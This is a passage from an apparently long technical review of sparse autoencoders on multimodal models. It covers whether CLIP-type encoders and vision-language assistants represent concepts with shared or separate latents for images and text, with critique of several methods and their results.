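| AIMv2 | 44.3 | 49.3 | 52.2 | 74.5 |

The full method improves on TopK for every encoder, but for CLIP it recovers only 7 of the 38 points that the ordinary dictionary loses. In a separate set of runs on CLIP, with an expansion factor of 8 and weaker penalties, increasing the number of active latents from 16 to 64 raised the full method's accuracy from 32.1% to 43.6%, but the ordinary dictionary's only from 29.5% to 32.6%. Extra active latents apparently do little to improve matching unless training encourages images and captions to share them.

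Some of the group-sparse model's improvement may come from its separate offsets for images and text rather than from the penalty. The standard autoencoder has one offset for both. Separate offsets can absorb the constant part of the modality gap, which would otherwise take up latents. Testing an ordinary TopK dictionary with two offsets would show how much of the improvement comes from this change.

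Shared latents are also easier to name. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, then listed the latents whose directions contributed most to its decision, naming them by Rao and colleagues' method. The list included "cactus" and "polar bear" with the ordinary dictionary, and "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with the group-sparse one. The latter names pointed to a known flaw in the photo collection, where hair colour is correlated with gender. This is only one example, but it fits the naming problem described earlier.

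### Can a split dictionary always be improved?

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a fully split dictionary is not the only option if every matching pair has a similarity above some positive number. Suppose a dictionary with $p$ latents reconstructs $n$ such pairs exactly, with at most $K$ active latents per input, and no image shares an active latent with its caption. Then there is another dictionary, with $p + n$ latents and at most $K + 1$ active per input, that gives every pair overlapping codes.

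As the previous section noted, a similar image-caption pair without shared latents must have an active image direction $d_1$ and an active text direction $d_2$ with positive cosine similarity. The proof splits $d_2$ into a part along $d_1$ and a perpendicular remainder, and adds the remainder to the dictionary as a new latent. If the cosine similarity is 0.3 and the caption activated the text latent at 0.5, it now activates the image latent at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the new latent at about 0.48. The caption now shares a latent with the image, and its reconstruction is unchanged.

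The theorem shows that exact reconstruction does not require separate latents for images and text. It gives little evidence about whether a useful shared dictionary exists, because the construction adds one latent for every pair, so the dictionary grows with the dataset. The overlap can also be very small, and the shared latent need not represent what the image and caption have in common, since the proof requires only that two directions are somewhat similar. The evidence that a dictionary of ordinary size can share latents comes from the experiments.

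*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) applies a related penalty to assistants, but groups the image tokens of one picture into regions instead of pairing images with captions. One term encourages a latent to cover a whole region, and another discourages different regions from using the same latents. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and a coherent region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The agreement between what a latent responded to in images and in text rose by only about 3% on average. The penalty applied only to image tokens, so any improvement across modalities was indirect.

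### Equal energy in images and text

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. They define a latent's energy as its average squared activation, and assume that a latent for a truly shared concept has the same energy in both modalities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_s^{\text{img}})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(z_s^{\text{txt}})^2\big] .$$

Photographs and captions may not meet this condition. A photograph of a parrot on a branch also shows leaves, sky and the colour green, while its caption may mention only the parrot. A good latent for green would then be active more often on photographs than on captions. The researchers' classification allows for this by counting a latent as shared even if one modality has up to 19 times the energy of the other.

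The training loss does not impose the condition directly. The aligned SAE is a matching-pursuit SAE with an extra term that lowers the loss when the codes of matching pairs are similar:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \cos\big(z_i^{\text{img}}, z_i^{\text{txt}}\big) ,$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch. If a pair's codes are identical, they have equal energy, so a dictionary that did perfectly on this term would satisfy the assumption. The reverse does not hold. A latent that responds to parrots in photographs and kitchens in captions could have equal energy in both, but it would not make matching codes more similar. The penalty is therefore a stronger demand than the assumption behind it, and it needs matched pairs.

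The weight on this term has to be small, around 0.0001. In the researchers' tests on CLIP, lower weights had almost no effect. Above 0.001, training produced latents that were active on every input. These latents carry no information about content and make all pairs of codes more similar, whether or not they match.

A penalty that favours shared latents might also create them where the correct dictionary has separate ones. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial embeddings made from known dictionaries, with similarities like those of CLIP embeddings. In the first test, each concept had clearly different directions in the two modalities, so the correct dictionary had separate latents. The plain and aligned autoencoders recovered it about equally well, with average similarities of 0.83 and 0.81 between their latents' activation patterns and the true ones.

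In the second test, each concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities, so the correct latents were shared. The plain version scored 0.29 and learned spurious single-modality latents, while the aligned version scored 0.52. Both reconstructed the data almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99). A dictionary can therefore be split by modality even when the underlying concepts are shared, and the split does not show up in the reconstruction error or the sparsity.

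The aligned version's score of 0.52 is still well below the scores in the first test, so the recovery is at best partial. The tests also cover only the two extremes, while real concepts may have directions that are similar but not identical. The tests do not show at what point the penalty would begin to merge latents that should stay separate.

### Removing the single-modality latents

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both versions on a million LAION pairs from each of six encoders, two of them from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The extra term lowered R² by at most 0.022. The table shows how much of the total bridge score involves a shared latent, and how much removing all single-modality latents lowers matching accuracy among 256 candidates. Each cell gives the plain version first, then the aligned version.

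| Encoder | Bridge total involving a shared latent | Fall in matching accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 25% → 81% | 22 → 12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61% → 80% | 4 → 2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 80% → 94% | 4 → 2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 90% → 94% | 0 → 0 |
| SigLIP | 58% → 69% | 2 → 1 |
| SigLIP2 | 42% → 60% | 1 → −1 |

The paper concludes that shared latents "carry the entire cross-modal alignment signal". The table comes close to showing this for four of the encoders. SigLIP2 is a weak test, because even its original embeddings match only 36% of these LAION pairs. CLIP ViT-B/32 is a clear exception. Removing its single-modality latents lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 76.0%, so those latents must still carry information about content. An ordinary TopK dictionary for the same encoder lost only 5 points in this test. The aligned version performs much better than plain matching pursuit,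 which was an unusually poor starting point.

The result is also weaker on other data. On COCO, removing the single-modality latents lowered matching accuracy for all six encoders, by 3 to 10 points. ImageNet classification hardly changed, improving by 0.7 points on average. These figures all compare reconstructions made with and without those latents, so they don't measure the information missing from both. Even the full dictionary's reconstructions lose a lot. CLIP ViT-B/32 classifies 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly with its original embeddings, but only 35% with these reconstructions.

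The same intervention can test whether single-modality latents account for the modality gap. If they do, removing them should bring the image and text embeddings together. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION, removing them reduced the distance between the centres of the two groups from 0.72 to 0.04. That drop alone is not impressive, because subtracting each modality's average embedding does the same, and it raised matching accuracy by 1.6 points.

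The two groups can still differ in shape after their centres coincide. To test for this, the researchers measured the distance from each embedding to its tenth-nearest image embedding and used it to classify embeddings as captions or images. Accuracy was 100% with the original embeddings, 99% after subtracting the averages, and 63% after removing the single-modality latents, where chance is 50%. The modality gap is therefore more than a constant offset, and single-modality latents account for most of what this test detects. A few very active ones produce the nearly constant part of the gap. Others represent things like badly cropped pictures or the typical wording of news headlines, which have no natural counterpart in the other modality.

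"Closing the gap without loss" fairly describes the larger encoders on data like the training set, but CLIP ViT-B/32 loses 12 points when the gap is closed.

A practical use of the separation is editing an image search with text. To find a blue version of a red shoe, a user can add the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of the shoe's photograph. But the text embedding also contains information specific to text, so the sum does not resemble an image embedding. Adding only the shared latents of the text reduces this problem. For SigLIP2, the distance test distinguished edited embeddings from real image embeddings with 99% accuracy when the full text embedding was added, and 61% when only the shared latents were added. Search results on a fashion dataset improved for all six encoders, but by no more than 1.8 points.

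### Linked pairs or shared latents?

For most of the encoders in these experiments, an aligned dictionary can match images with captions even when no linked pairs of single-modality latents remain. Describing how these encoders align the two modalities therefore does not require the linked pairs that, according to Papadimitriou and colleagues, connect images with text.

A strongly split dictionary needs the links, so they were not necessarily an error. An aligned dictionary describes the same embeddings differently, with nearly the same reconstruction error. Each account is correct about its own dictionary. One reasonable basis for preferring a dictionary is that it can match pairs with fewer latents.

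Dictionaries trained with these penalties also need stricter evidence than ordinary ones. The group and alignment penalties both directly reward overlap between the codes of matching pairs, so a higher count of shared latents mostly shows that training worked. The ImageNet test is more informative because its class names and test pictures were not training pairs. The artificial data are even more informative because the correct answer is known.

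### Building sparsity into CLIP's own training

Sparse CLIP, by Qin and colleagues, modifies CLIP itself instead of adding a separate autoencoder. It widens the final projection of each encoder 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296 output units, and adds a ReLU that sets negative outputs to zero. Training uses CLIP's usual contrastive loss, with no decoder, reconstruction error or sparsity penalty.

Sparsity arises because the outputs cannot be negative. In ordinary CLIP, a mismatched image and caption can have a similarity of zero or less even if every coordinate is in use, because positive and negative products cancel. Without negative values, the similarity reaches zero only if the two have no active units in common. A matching pair needs common active units to have a high similarity. The loss therefore pushes each unit to respond to something that an image and its own caption share and that other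 captions lack.

Both changes were necessary in small trials with 15 million pairs: ReLU without the extra width lowered accuracy, and extra width without ReLU did not help. Imposing sparsity from the start, with TopK or an L1 penalty, gave lower accuracy than ReLU, which lets sparsity develop gradually. Sparsity also depends on the temperature in CLIP's loss, which sets how sharply the loss separates matches from near misses. Limiting this sharpness made the outputs sparser, but a very strict limit reduced accuracy substantially.

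They then trained two versions of a ViT-L/14 model on 2.2 billion pairs, one with 0.66% of units active and one with 0.47%, and compared both with an ordinary CLIP. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Sparser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six object-recognition sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Finding the image for a caption (COCO) | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
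| Finding the caption for an image (COCO) | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity barely hurts classification, but image-caption retrieval gets worse as sparsity increases. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often describe several things. If they are right, the units may be easy to interpret partly because they leave out secondary content.

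As the previous section reported, most units respond to both images and text. They already did after 1% of training, so they did not begin as separate image and text units that later merged. What a unit represents can still change as training continues. One unit responded at first to red fruit and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, the plant that bears them. Another responded at first to football players in general and later to Lionel Messi.

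Researchers can easily name a unit by feeding single words to the text encoder and seeing which activate it most. For most units, these words were a good match for the images that activated the unit. A unit for Britain responded to banknotes, buildings and food in images, and mainly to city names in text.

The main drawback is that researchers have to train a new model from scratch. The wider projection also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and the factor of 72 was the largest that fit in processor memory. The sparse model performs about as well as ordinary CLIP, but it is unclear whether this is because sparsity does no harm or because the extra parameters make up for it.

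### Is the split in the dictionary or in CLIP?

Sparse CLIP's units are mostly shared between images and text, which shows that a model can perform about as well as CLIP on classification with a common set of units. This does not prove that sparse autoencoders cause the split between image and text latents in ordinary CLIP, because comparing Sparse CLIP's units with a dictionary for ordinary CLIP changes both the model and the method of analysis. Ordinary CLIP may represent the same content differently, and Qin and colleagues say that insights from their models do not directly transfer to it.

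Better evidence comes from experiments that keep CLIP fixed and change only the dictionary. On COCO embeddings from the same CLIP encoder, the group penalty alone raised the number of latents active in both modalities from 5,364 to 6,987. The alignment penalty greatly increased the role of shared latents in CLIP ViT-B/32 with little change in reconstruction. In the artificial data, plain training split concepts that were designed to be shared. Together, these results show that the training method causes at least part of the split.

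Some of the split between image and text latents probably also comes from CLIP itself. Image crops and the wording of headlines are real differences between the modalities, and even the best of these dictionaries matches pictures with class names far less well than CLIP does. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the 768-dimensional vectors that Sparse CLIP computes just before its wide projection would help separate the two causes. If the autoencoder's latents also split by modality, even though Sparse CLIP's own units are mostly shared, the autoencoder method would be the more likely cause.

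The penalties also rest on the assumption that one decoder direction can represent a concept in both modalities. If a concept's direction differs between images and text, as Lee and colleagues argue, a shared latent's direction is a compromise between the two and reconstructs both imperfectly.

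## Whether a concept has the same direction in images and text

Lee and colleagues tested on four encoders whether a concept has the same direction in images and text, and concluded that it need not. They write an image embedding $x$ and the embedding $y$ of its caption as

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i , \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, which is the same for the image and its caption. The vectors $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$, both of length 1, are the concept's directions in images and in text. If the two differ, the concept shows what Lee and colleagues call cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

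### Measuring the distance between matched latents

Nobody can observe these directions, so the researchers estimated them using the decoder directions of two TopK dictionaries, one trained on COCO's image embeddings and the other on its caption embeddings. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents, with 8 active per input. To match image latents with text latents, the researchers calculated the correlation between each image latent's activation on a picture and each text latent's activation on its caption. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two decoder directions.

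In four CLIP-type encoders (CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP), strongly correlated latents tended to have closer directions, but even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more did not cluster near a distance of zero. Larger versions of the four encoders gave the same result. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, or about 55 degrees. A pair that responded to policemen had a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of this size are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so their directions are related but far from identical.

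Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training could cause the mismatch. Training makes matching pairs more similar, and common concepts contribute more to that similarity, so rare concepts may end up less well aligned. A larger distance between the image and text directions of rare concepts would not be enough to confirm this, because dictionaries also estimate those directions less reliably.

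They also prove that any modality gap implies heterogeneity in at least one concept. If every $\phi_i$ equalled $\psi_i$, the two sums above would be identical and there would be no gap. But the equations have no term for content that is in a photograph but not in its caption, or for a component common to all images. The proof adds little to the measurements because it has to count any such difference as a difference in direction.

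### Why reconstruction favours two latents

The same equations predict what a single dictionary trained on both kinds of embedding will learn. Lee and colleagues analyse a simplified autoencoder that activates one latent per input, in the limit where concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together. If there are at least two latents per concept, reconstruction error is lowest when each concept has one latent for its image direction and another for its text direction. Minimising the error therefore splits the latents by modality, whereas in Papadimitriou and colleagues' explanation the sparsity rule can cause the split by amplifying a small difference in encoder scores.

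Making a dictionary smaller doesn't reliably produce latents shared between images and text. When there are too few latents, some directions have to share one. The best single replacement for two equally strong directions lies halfway between them. If their cosine similarity is $\rho$, the replacement adds a total error of $1-\rho$ times the mean squared activation of either one, so merging the closest directions adds the least error, whatever they mean. Suppose the image directions for wolves and huskies have a cosine similarity of 0.7, while the image and text directions for wolves have one of 0.5. A dictionary that is one latent short would merge wolf pictures with husky pictures before wolf pictures with wolf captions, because the first merge adds an error of 0.3 times the mean squared activation and the second adds 0.5 times.

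### What it costs to share a latent

The group-sparse and aligned methods favor using the same latents for images and captions. Lee and colleagues worked out the effect of both penalties for a single concept. In one example, the concept's image and text directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and its activation is 1.

With separate latents, both reconstructions are perfect, but the codes do not overlap and the alignment term gives no reward. A shared latent points halfway between the two directions, 30 degrees from each. Its activation is $\cos 30° = 0.87$ for both the image and the caption, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 in each reconstruction, or 0.5 in total. The reward is the product of the two activations times the penalty's weight $\lambda$, or $0.75\lambda$. Sharing becomes the better option when $0.75\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, which happens at $\lambda = 0.67$. In general, the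 threshold and the error in each modality are

$$\lambda^* = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho} , \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] .$$

The error at $\rho = 0.5$ is thus a quarter of the concept's mean squared activation. In the same example, the group-sparse penalty also merges the two directions when its weight passes about 0.65. Above about 1.22, the penalty outweighs the benefit of reconstructing the concept, and the best solution leaves the concept out.

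These thresholds are not practical settings, because the real aligned SAE compares codes rescaled to length 1 and uses a far smaller weight.

The loss of reconstruction accuracy from sharing a latent also depends on allowing only one active latent per concept. With two, the caption can activate the image latent and a second latent for the perpendicular remainder, as in Kaushik and colleagues' proof, so both reconstructions are exact and the codes overlap. But the caption then needs an extra active latent, which in a TopK dictionary takes the place of another latent. Sharing therefore reduces either accuracy or sparsity.

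Lee and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial embeddings with 1,024 concepts shared between images and text, 512 found only in images and 512 found only in text. They set the distance between matching directions to 0.5, about what they had seen in real encoders. As they raised the weight of the alignment penalty, matching codes became more similar, but the autoencoders recovered the true directions less accurately. With the group-sparse penalty, raising the weight far enough reduced both similarity and accuracy.

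A plain shared dictionary also merged directions that were close but not identical, although it had 8,192 latents for 3,072 directions. The theory predicts no merging with so many latents. Dead latents, imperfect training or the presence of several concepts in each input could explain the merging. When the two directions were identical, the shared dictionary did better than separate ones, as expected.

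### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose training one dictionary on images and another on text, with no alignment term, and pairing their latents afterwards. They use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest sum of correlations. They then renumber the text latents so that each has the same number as its image partner. Renumbering doesn't change any latent's direction, so reconstruction stays the same.

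The pairing with the highest total correlation can exclude the most correlated pair. Suppose image latent A has a correlation of 0.7 with text latent 1 and 0.6 with text latent 2, while image latent B has correlations of 0.6 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with 1 leaves B with 2, for a total of 0.8. The algorithm instead pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.2. It also has to pair every active latent, including those with no counterpart in text, such as latents for cropped pictures.

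For the main comparison, the researchers trained dictionaries on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of 2.8 million web images and captions. Every method used 32 active latents per input and the same total number of parameters. The researchers matched COCO images with captions by comparing only the sparse codes. Recall@1 is the percentage of searches in which the correct image or caption comes first.

| Method | Squared error, COCO | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy, % |
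|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, with alignment penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching gives more than twice the image-to-text recall of the next best method, while the group-sparse dictionary is slightly better on ImageNet. All the codes lose a lot of information, since ImageNet accuracy is much higher with this encoder's original embeddings, at about 60%.

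The advantage is less consistent in other settings. The next table gives image-to-text Recall@1 and ImageNet accuracy for the shared, group-sparse and matched dictionaries, in that order.

| Encoder and active latents | Image-to-text Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 16 | 3.0 / 5.1 / 13.3 | 12.6 / 20.3 / 22.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 64 | 9.8 / 11.8 / 11.2 | 15.0 / 33.0 / 19.3 |
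| CLIP ViT-L/14, 32 | 18.2 / 14.2 / 22.6 | 38.9 / 45.0 / 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 32 | 8.9 / 10.1 / 21.0 | 18.7 / 34.3 / 29.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 32 | 26.5 / 23.7 / 27.4 | 50.9 / 53.9 / 42.4 |

On both ViT-L/14 encoders, the matched dictionaries classify ImageNet less accurately than a plain shared dictionary. On OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, their lead in image-to-text recall is smaller than the variation between training runs. They lead in text-to-image recall in every setting. On CLIP ViT-B/32, they do worse with 64 active latents than with 32, possibly because the extra latents are weaker and less reliably matched.

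The baselines also differ from the original methods. Lee and colleagues added the alignment penalty to a TopK autoencoder, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues designed it for matching pursuit and chose its weight by a sweep on that encoder. In the table, the penalty hardly changes reconstruction and slightly lowers recall, so its weight may have been wrong for TopK. The group-sparse baseline adds the full method's loss but omits its random mask and separate offsets. The comparison therefore shows how the penalties work on one shared encoder, but not that matching beats the published methods.

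A more important missing comparison is a plain shared dictionary with its latents paired by the Hungarian algorithm. This pairing is possible because the dictionary already has mostly separate latents for images and text. If it raised recall from 6.1 to about 16, the benefit would come from the matching and not from training separate dictionaries. Separate training by itself seems to gain little, since the reconstruction errors are nearly equal (0.090 and 0.089).

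Lee and colleagues also used the matched latents to edit image searches. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they found the text latent that responded most selectively to captions naming the object. They then added the decoder direction of the matching image latent to the embeddings of 100 pictures without the object. Searches with these edited embeddings found pictures of the object more reliably than searches edited with any of the shared dictionaries. The pairing is therefore useful, but this test does not show that the two directions need to differ. To check that directly, one could add the text latent's own direction to the same pictures. If that worked just as well, the measured angle would matter little in practice.

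### How much of the angle is estimation error?

A decoder direction is only an estimate of the direction that CLIP uses. To support treating it as an estimate, Lee and colleagues cite *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which proves that an autoencoder recovers the true directions when concepts are extremely sparse but can fail to do so in general.

Moderate errors in the dictionaries' estimates would be enough to produce the baseball result, even if CLIP has exactly one direction for baseball. Suppose each estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with that direction. If the two errors are independent, the estimates have a cosine similarity of $0.76^2 = 0.58$ with each other, a distance of 0.42.

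Repeated training runs on the same data show roughly how large the errors are. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' SigLIP2 dictionaries, only the most active latents kept nearly the same directions from run to run. Results for language models also vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents and found that many had no clear counterpart, although smaller dictionaries had more in common. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should measure consistency routinely, reports an agreement score of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries with suitable training.

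Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent recurred in about 75% of runs. The baseball pair, at 0.58, is below this threshold. Estimation error alone therefore probably doesn't fully explain the differences between image and text directions for common concepts, though it could for rare ones.

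These comparisons are indirect, because the dictionaries differ in data, encoder and sparsity. Lee and colleagues could resolve this by training two image dictionaries from different random seeds, pairing their latents by co-activation and measuring the distances in the same way. Only the distance beyond this baseline would be evidence of a difference between images and text. COCO has several captions per picture, so it would also allow a stricter control in which two text dictionaries encode different captions of the same picture. The two captions would match imperfectly, as an image and its caption do, but both would be text.

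Comparing single directions may also miss a subspace that images and text share. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that did not recur individually still spanned much the same subspace in every run, so different dictionaries had divided the same subspace in different ways. Similarly, several image latents related to baseball might together span the same subspace as several text latents, even if no image latent points in the same direction as a text latent.

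### One concept or two related ones

Even if the angle is real, the two latents may not represent the same concept. Co-activation shows only that they tend to respond to the same image–caption pairs. A correlation of 0.67 means one latent's activation accounts for about 45% of the variance in the other's. An image latent for green playing fields with players in uniform would correlate with a text latent for the word "baseball", but the two should have different directions. Such mixtures are more likely with only 8 active latents per input, because each latent probably has to cover several things that occur together, and pictures and captions combine different things. Pairs with a correlation above 0.8 are better evidence, but two things that nearly always appear together in COCO would also reach that level.

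Comparing the latents' effects is a stricter test. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several dictionaries on the same layer of an image encoder and paired their latents by direction. Li then removed the contribution of each latent and of its partner separately, and compared how the encoder's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners.

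Many of Li's pairs therefore failed even though both latents came from the same encoder and the same images. One reason is visible in Li's formula for the difference between two latents' contributions at the layer itself:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,q ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $q$ that of their activations across all image tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Identical directions do not help if the latents are active in different places, because $q$ is then low. Conversely, identical activations ($q = r = 1$) with the baseball pair's $c$ of 0.58 give an error of 0.84, far above the limit of 0.25. If both baseball latents did respond to exactly the same things, exchanging their directions would still change an embedding considerably.

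Controlled examples could show whether the image latent and the text latent respond to the same things. Researchers could vary one element at a time, with pictures and captions of an empty stadium, a bat on its own, a softball game and a cricket match. If the image latent responded to the empty stadium but the text latent did not respond to a caption describing it, they would represent two related concepts. If the two responded alike throughout, and their directions were further apart than those of the same-modality control, they would be better described as one concept with two directions.

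Researchers could also test for a pattern across concepts by fitting a single rotation from image directions to text directions on half of the matched pairs and applying it to the other half. If the rotation removed most of the distance between the held-out pairs, the mismatch would come from a general difference between the two encoders rather than from accidental mismatches between concepts. If it didn't, the test would be inconclusive, because the difference between the encoders could vary from concept to concept.

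A concept could also have one shared direction plus an addition specific to each modality. If the image and text directions for baseball each consist of 0.76 times a common direction and 0.65 times a perpendicular direction specific to that modality, their cosine similarity is again 0.58. Dhimoïla and colleagues built their artificial data so that both descriptions reconstruct the same embeddings. One dictionary has separate image and text directions for each concept, and the other has shared directions with modality-specific additions, which requires almost twice as many active latents. The embeddings can be evidence for one description over the other only if the shared part and the addition sometimes vary independently, for instance if some baseball photographs contain much more of the image-specific part than others. If the proportion never changes, the two descriptions are equivalent,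 and the only reason to choose separate directions is that they require fewer active latents.

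## Sparse autoencoders trained inside vision-language assistants

A dictionary trained on CLIP's joint embedding encodes one vector for a picture and one for its caption. The language model in a vision-language assistant instead processes a sequence of image and word tokens, and a dictionary trained on one of its layers encodes each token separately. CLIP is also trained directly to place a picture close to its caption, while an assistant is trained only to produce the right text. The results for CLIP therefore don't show whether images and text share latents inside an assistant.

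### Hundreds of image tokens per picture

LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 image tokens, while a short caption may have only 40 word tokens. A dictionary trained on every token would get about 94% of its data from image positions, and most of its latents would probably go to visual detail. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) stress the need to balance the two kinds of token. They trained dictionaries on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, the successor of LLaVA-1.5, using 1.5 billion tokens drawn at random from 1.2 million captioned pictures. They shuffled the tokens so that no batch would consist mainly of patches from a few pictures. The data is still less varied than the number of tokens suggests, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

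Training data strongly affects how many latents a token activates. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of the same design on either text alone or web documents that combine text and pictures. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the dictionary trained on mixed documents had 192.5 active latents per token, and the text-trained one had 94.5. In Chameleon-7B, an assistant that turns pictures into tokens without a CLIP encoder, the mixed-data dictionary had 50 and the text-trained one had almost 25,000, too many to be sparse.

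The choice of layer matters because information moves between positions. In LLaVA, each token can receive information only from earlier tokens, and the picture usually comes before the words. When it does, attention can copy information about the picture into the word tokens, but not information about the question into the image tokens. A parrot latent that is active on the word "it" after a photograph of a parrot may therefore be responding to information copied from the image tokens.

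Rajaram and colleagues located this transfer by setting all image tokens to zero at one layer and grading how coherent the model's description of the picture remained. This severely damaged coherence in the early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. A coherent description can still be wrong, so the test does not prove that the later image tokens are useless. However, adding a steering vector to the image tokens also changed the output less and less at deeper layers. A latent on an image token in a late layer may therefore be easy to interpret but have little influence on the answer.

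This also makes reconstruction quality harder to check. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced only the image tokens with their reconstructions, accuracy on three visual question-answering tests fell slightly. Such a small drop would be weak evidence of a good dictionary beyond layer 12, because the model hardly uses image tokens there. When they replaced every token, accuracy fell almost to chance and the answers became incoherent. They attribute this to the training data, which was mainly captions, whereas the tests asked complex multiple-choice questions. The dictionaries' extreme sparsity, about 5 active latents per token, may also have contributed.

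### What the latents respond to in pictures

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) introduced the first automatic method for describing an assistant's latents. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, with 131,072 latents and 256 active per token. For training data, they used the assistant's fine-tuning set of 779,000 examples in their original format. Doubling the number of latents did not lower the loss.

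To describe a latent, they averaged its activation over the 576 basic image tokens in each picture, for 46,684 pictures, and took the five pictures with the highest averages. They blacked out the patches where the latent was inactive and asked a larger assistant, LLaVA-OV-72B, what the remaining patches had in common. A segmentation model then marked everything in the pictures that matched the description. The score was the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the marked and active regions divided by the total area they cover.

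Across 5,000 sampled latents, the average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random pictures. It was highest for materials, at 0.39, and lowest for colours, at 0.10. GPT-4o judged 89% of a sample of descriptions correct, while human experts accepted 75% of the 60 they checked. The descriptions are therefore far better than chance, although the active patches often cover only part of the thing described or spill over its edges.

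Liao and colleagues aim to make a latent's active patches fit objects better by using region penalties. They group nearby patches that attend strongly to one another into 20 regions per picture, and measure overlap as the IoU between a latent's active patches and the best-fitting region. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL, the penalties raised this overlap from 0.516 to 0.594. The reconstructions still explained more than 99% of the variance, with about 180 to 215 active latents per token instead of 256.

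The improvement is partly circular because the same grouping method produced the regions used to train the dictionary and those used to score it. Independent, hand-drawn object outlines would be a better test. The figures also don't show that this dictionary is better than Zhang and colleagues', because Zhang and colleagues' score compares the active patches with one described concept, while Liao and colleagues' score uses whichever of the 20 regions fits best.

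An ablation also suggests that the method works by confining latents to single regions, rather than by making each region's patches use the same latents, which was its stated aim. The penalty on using one latent in several regions raised the IoU from 0.524 to 0.568 by itself, while the penalty meant to make a latent cover a whole region left it almost unchanged at 0.522. With both penalties, patches in the same region shared fewer latents than in the plain dictionary, with an average overlap of 0.153 instead of 0.199.

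In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) group latents instead of patches. They train a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, so that latents for trucks and jeeps, for example, can share a vehicle group. Of the three assistants they tested, only LLaVA-1.5-13B had activations taken from its language model, at layer 39. The activations for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3 came from the image encoders, so those results belong with the work on CLIP and DINOv2.

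The coherence score represents each latent by an average of image embeddings, weighted by how strongly the latent responds to each image. A group's score is the average cosine similarity between its members' embeddings. For LLaVA on ImageNet, the groups averaged 0.896, compared with 0.747 for a Matryoshka dictionary. On COCO, the median group scored 0.997, which is suspiciously high, since distinct latents for trucks and jeeps should score lower. At 0.997, the members' average embeddings are practically identical, as they would be if the latents were duplicates or all responded to a very broad range of images.

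A test of the groups' effects is more convincing. Across 1,000 trials on Qwen3-VL with ten groups, raising all the latents in a group made the concept appear in 71.0% of the model's answers, and lowering them removed it in 40.1%. Changing only the best latent from each group gave 59.9% and 34.1%, and changing random latents gave 11.1% and 12.4%. The groups are useful for steering, but neither test compares a latent's response to pictures with its response to words.

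### Does sharing increase with depth?

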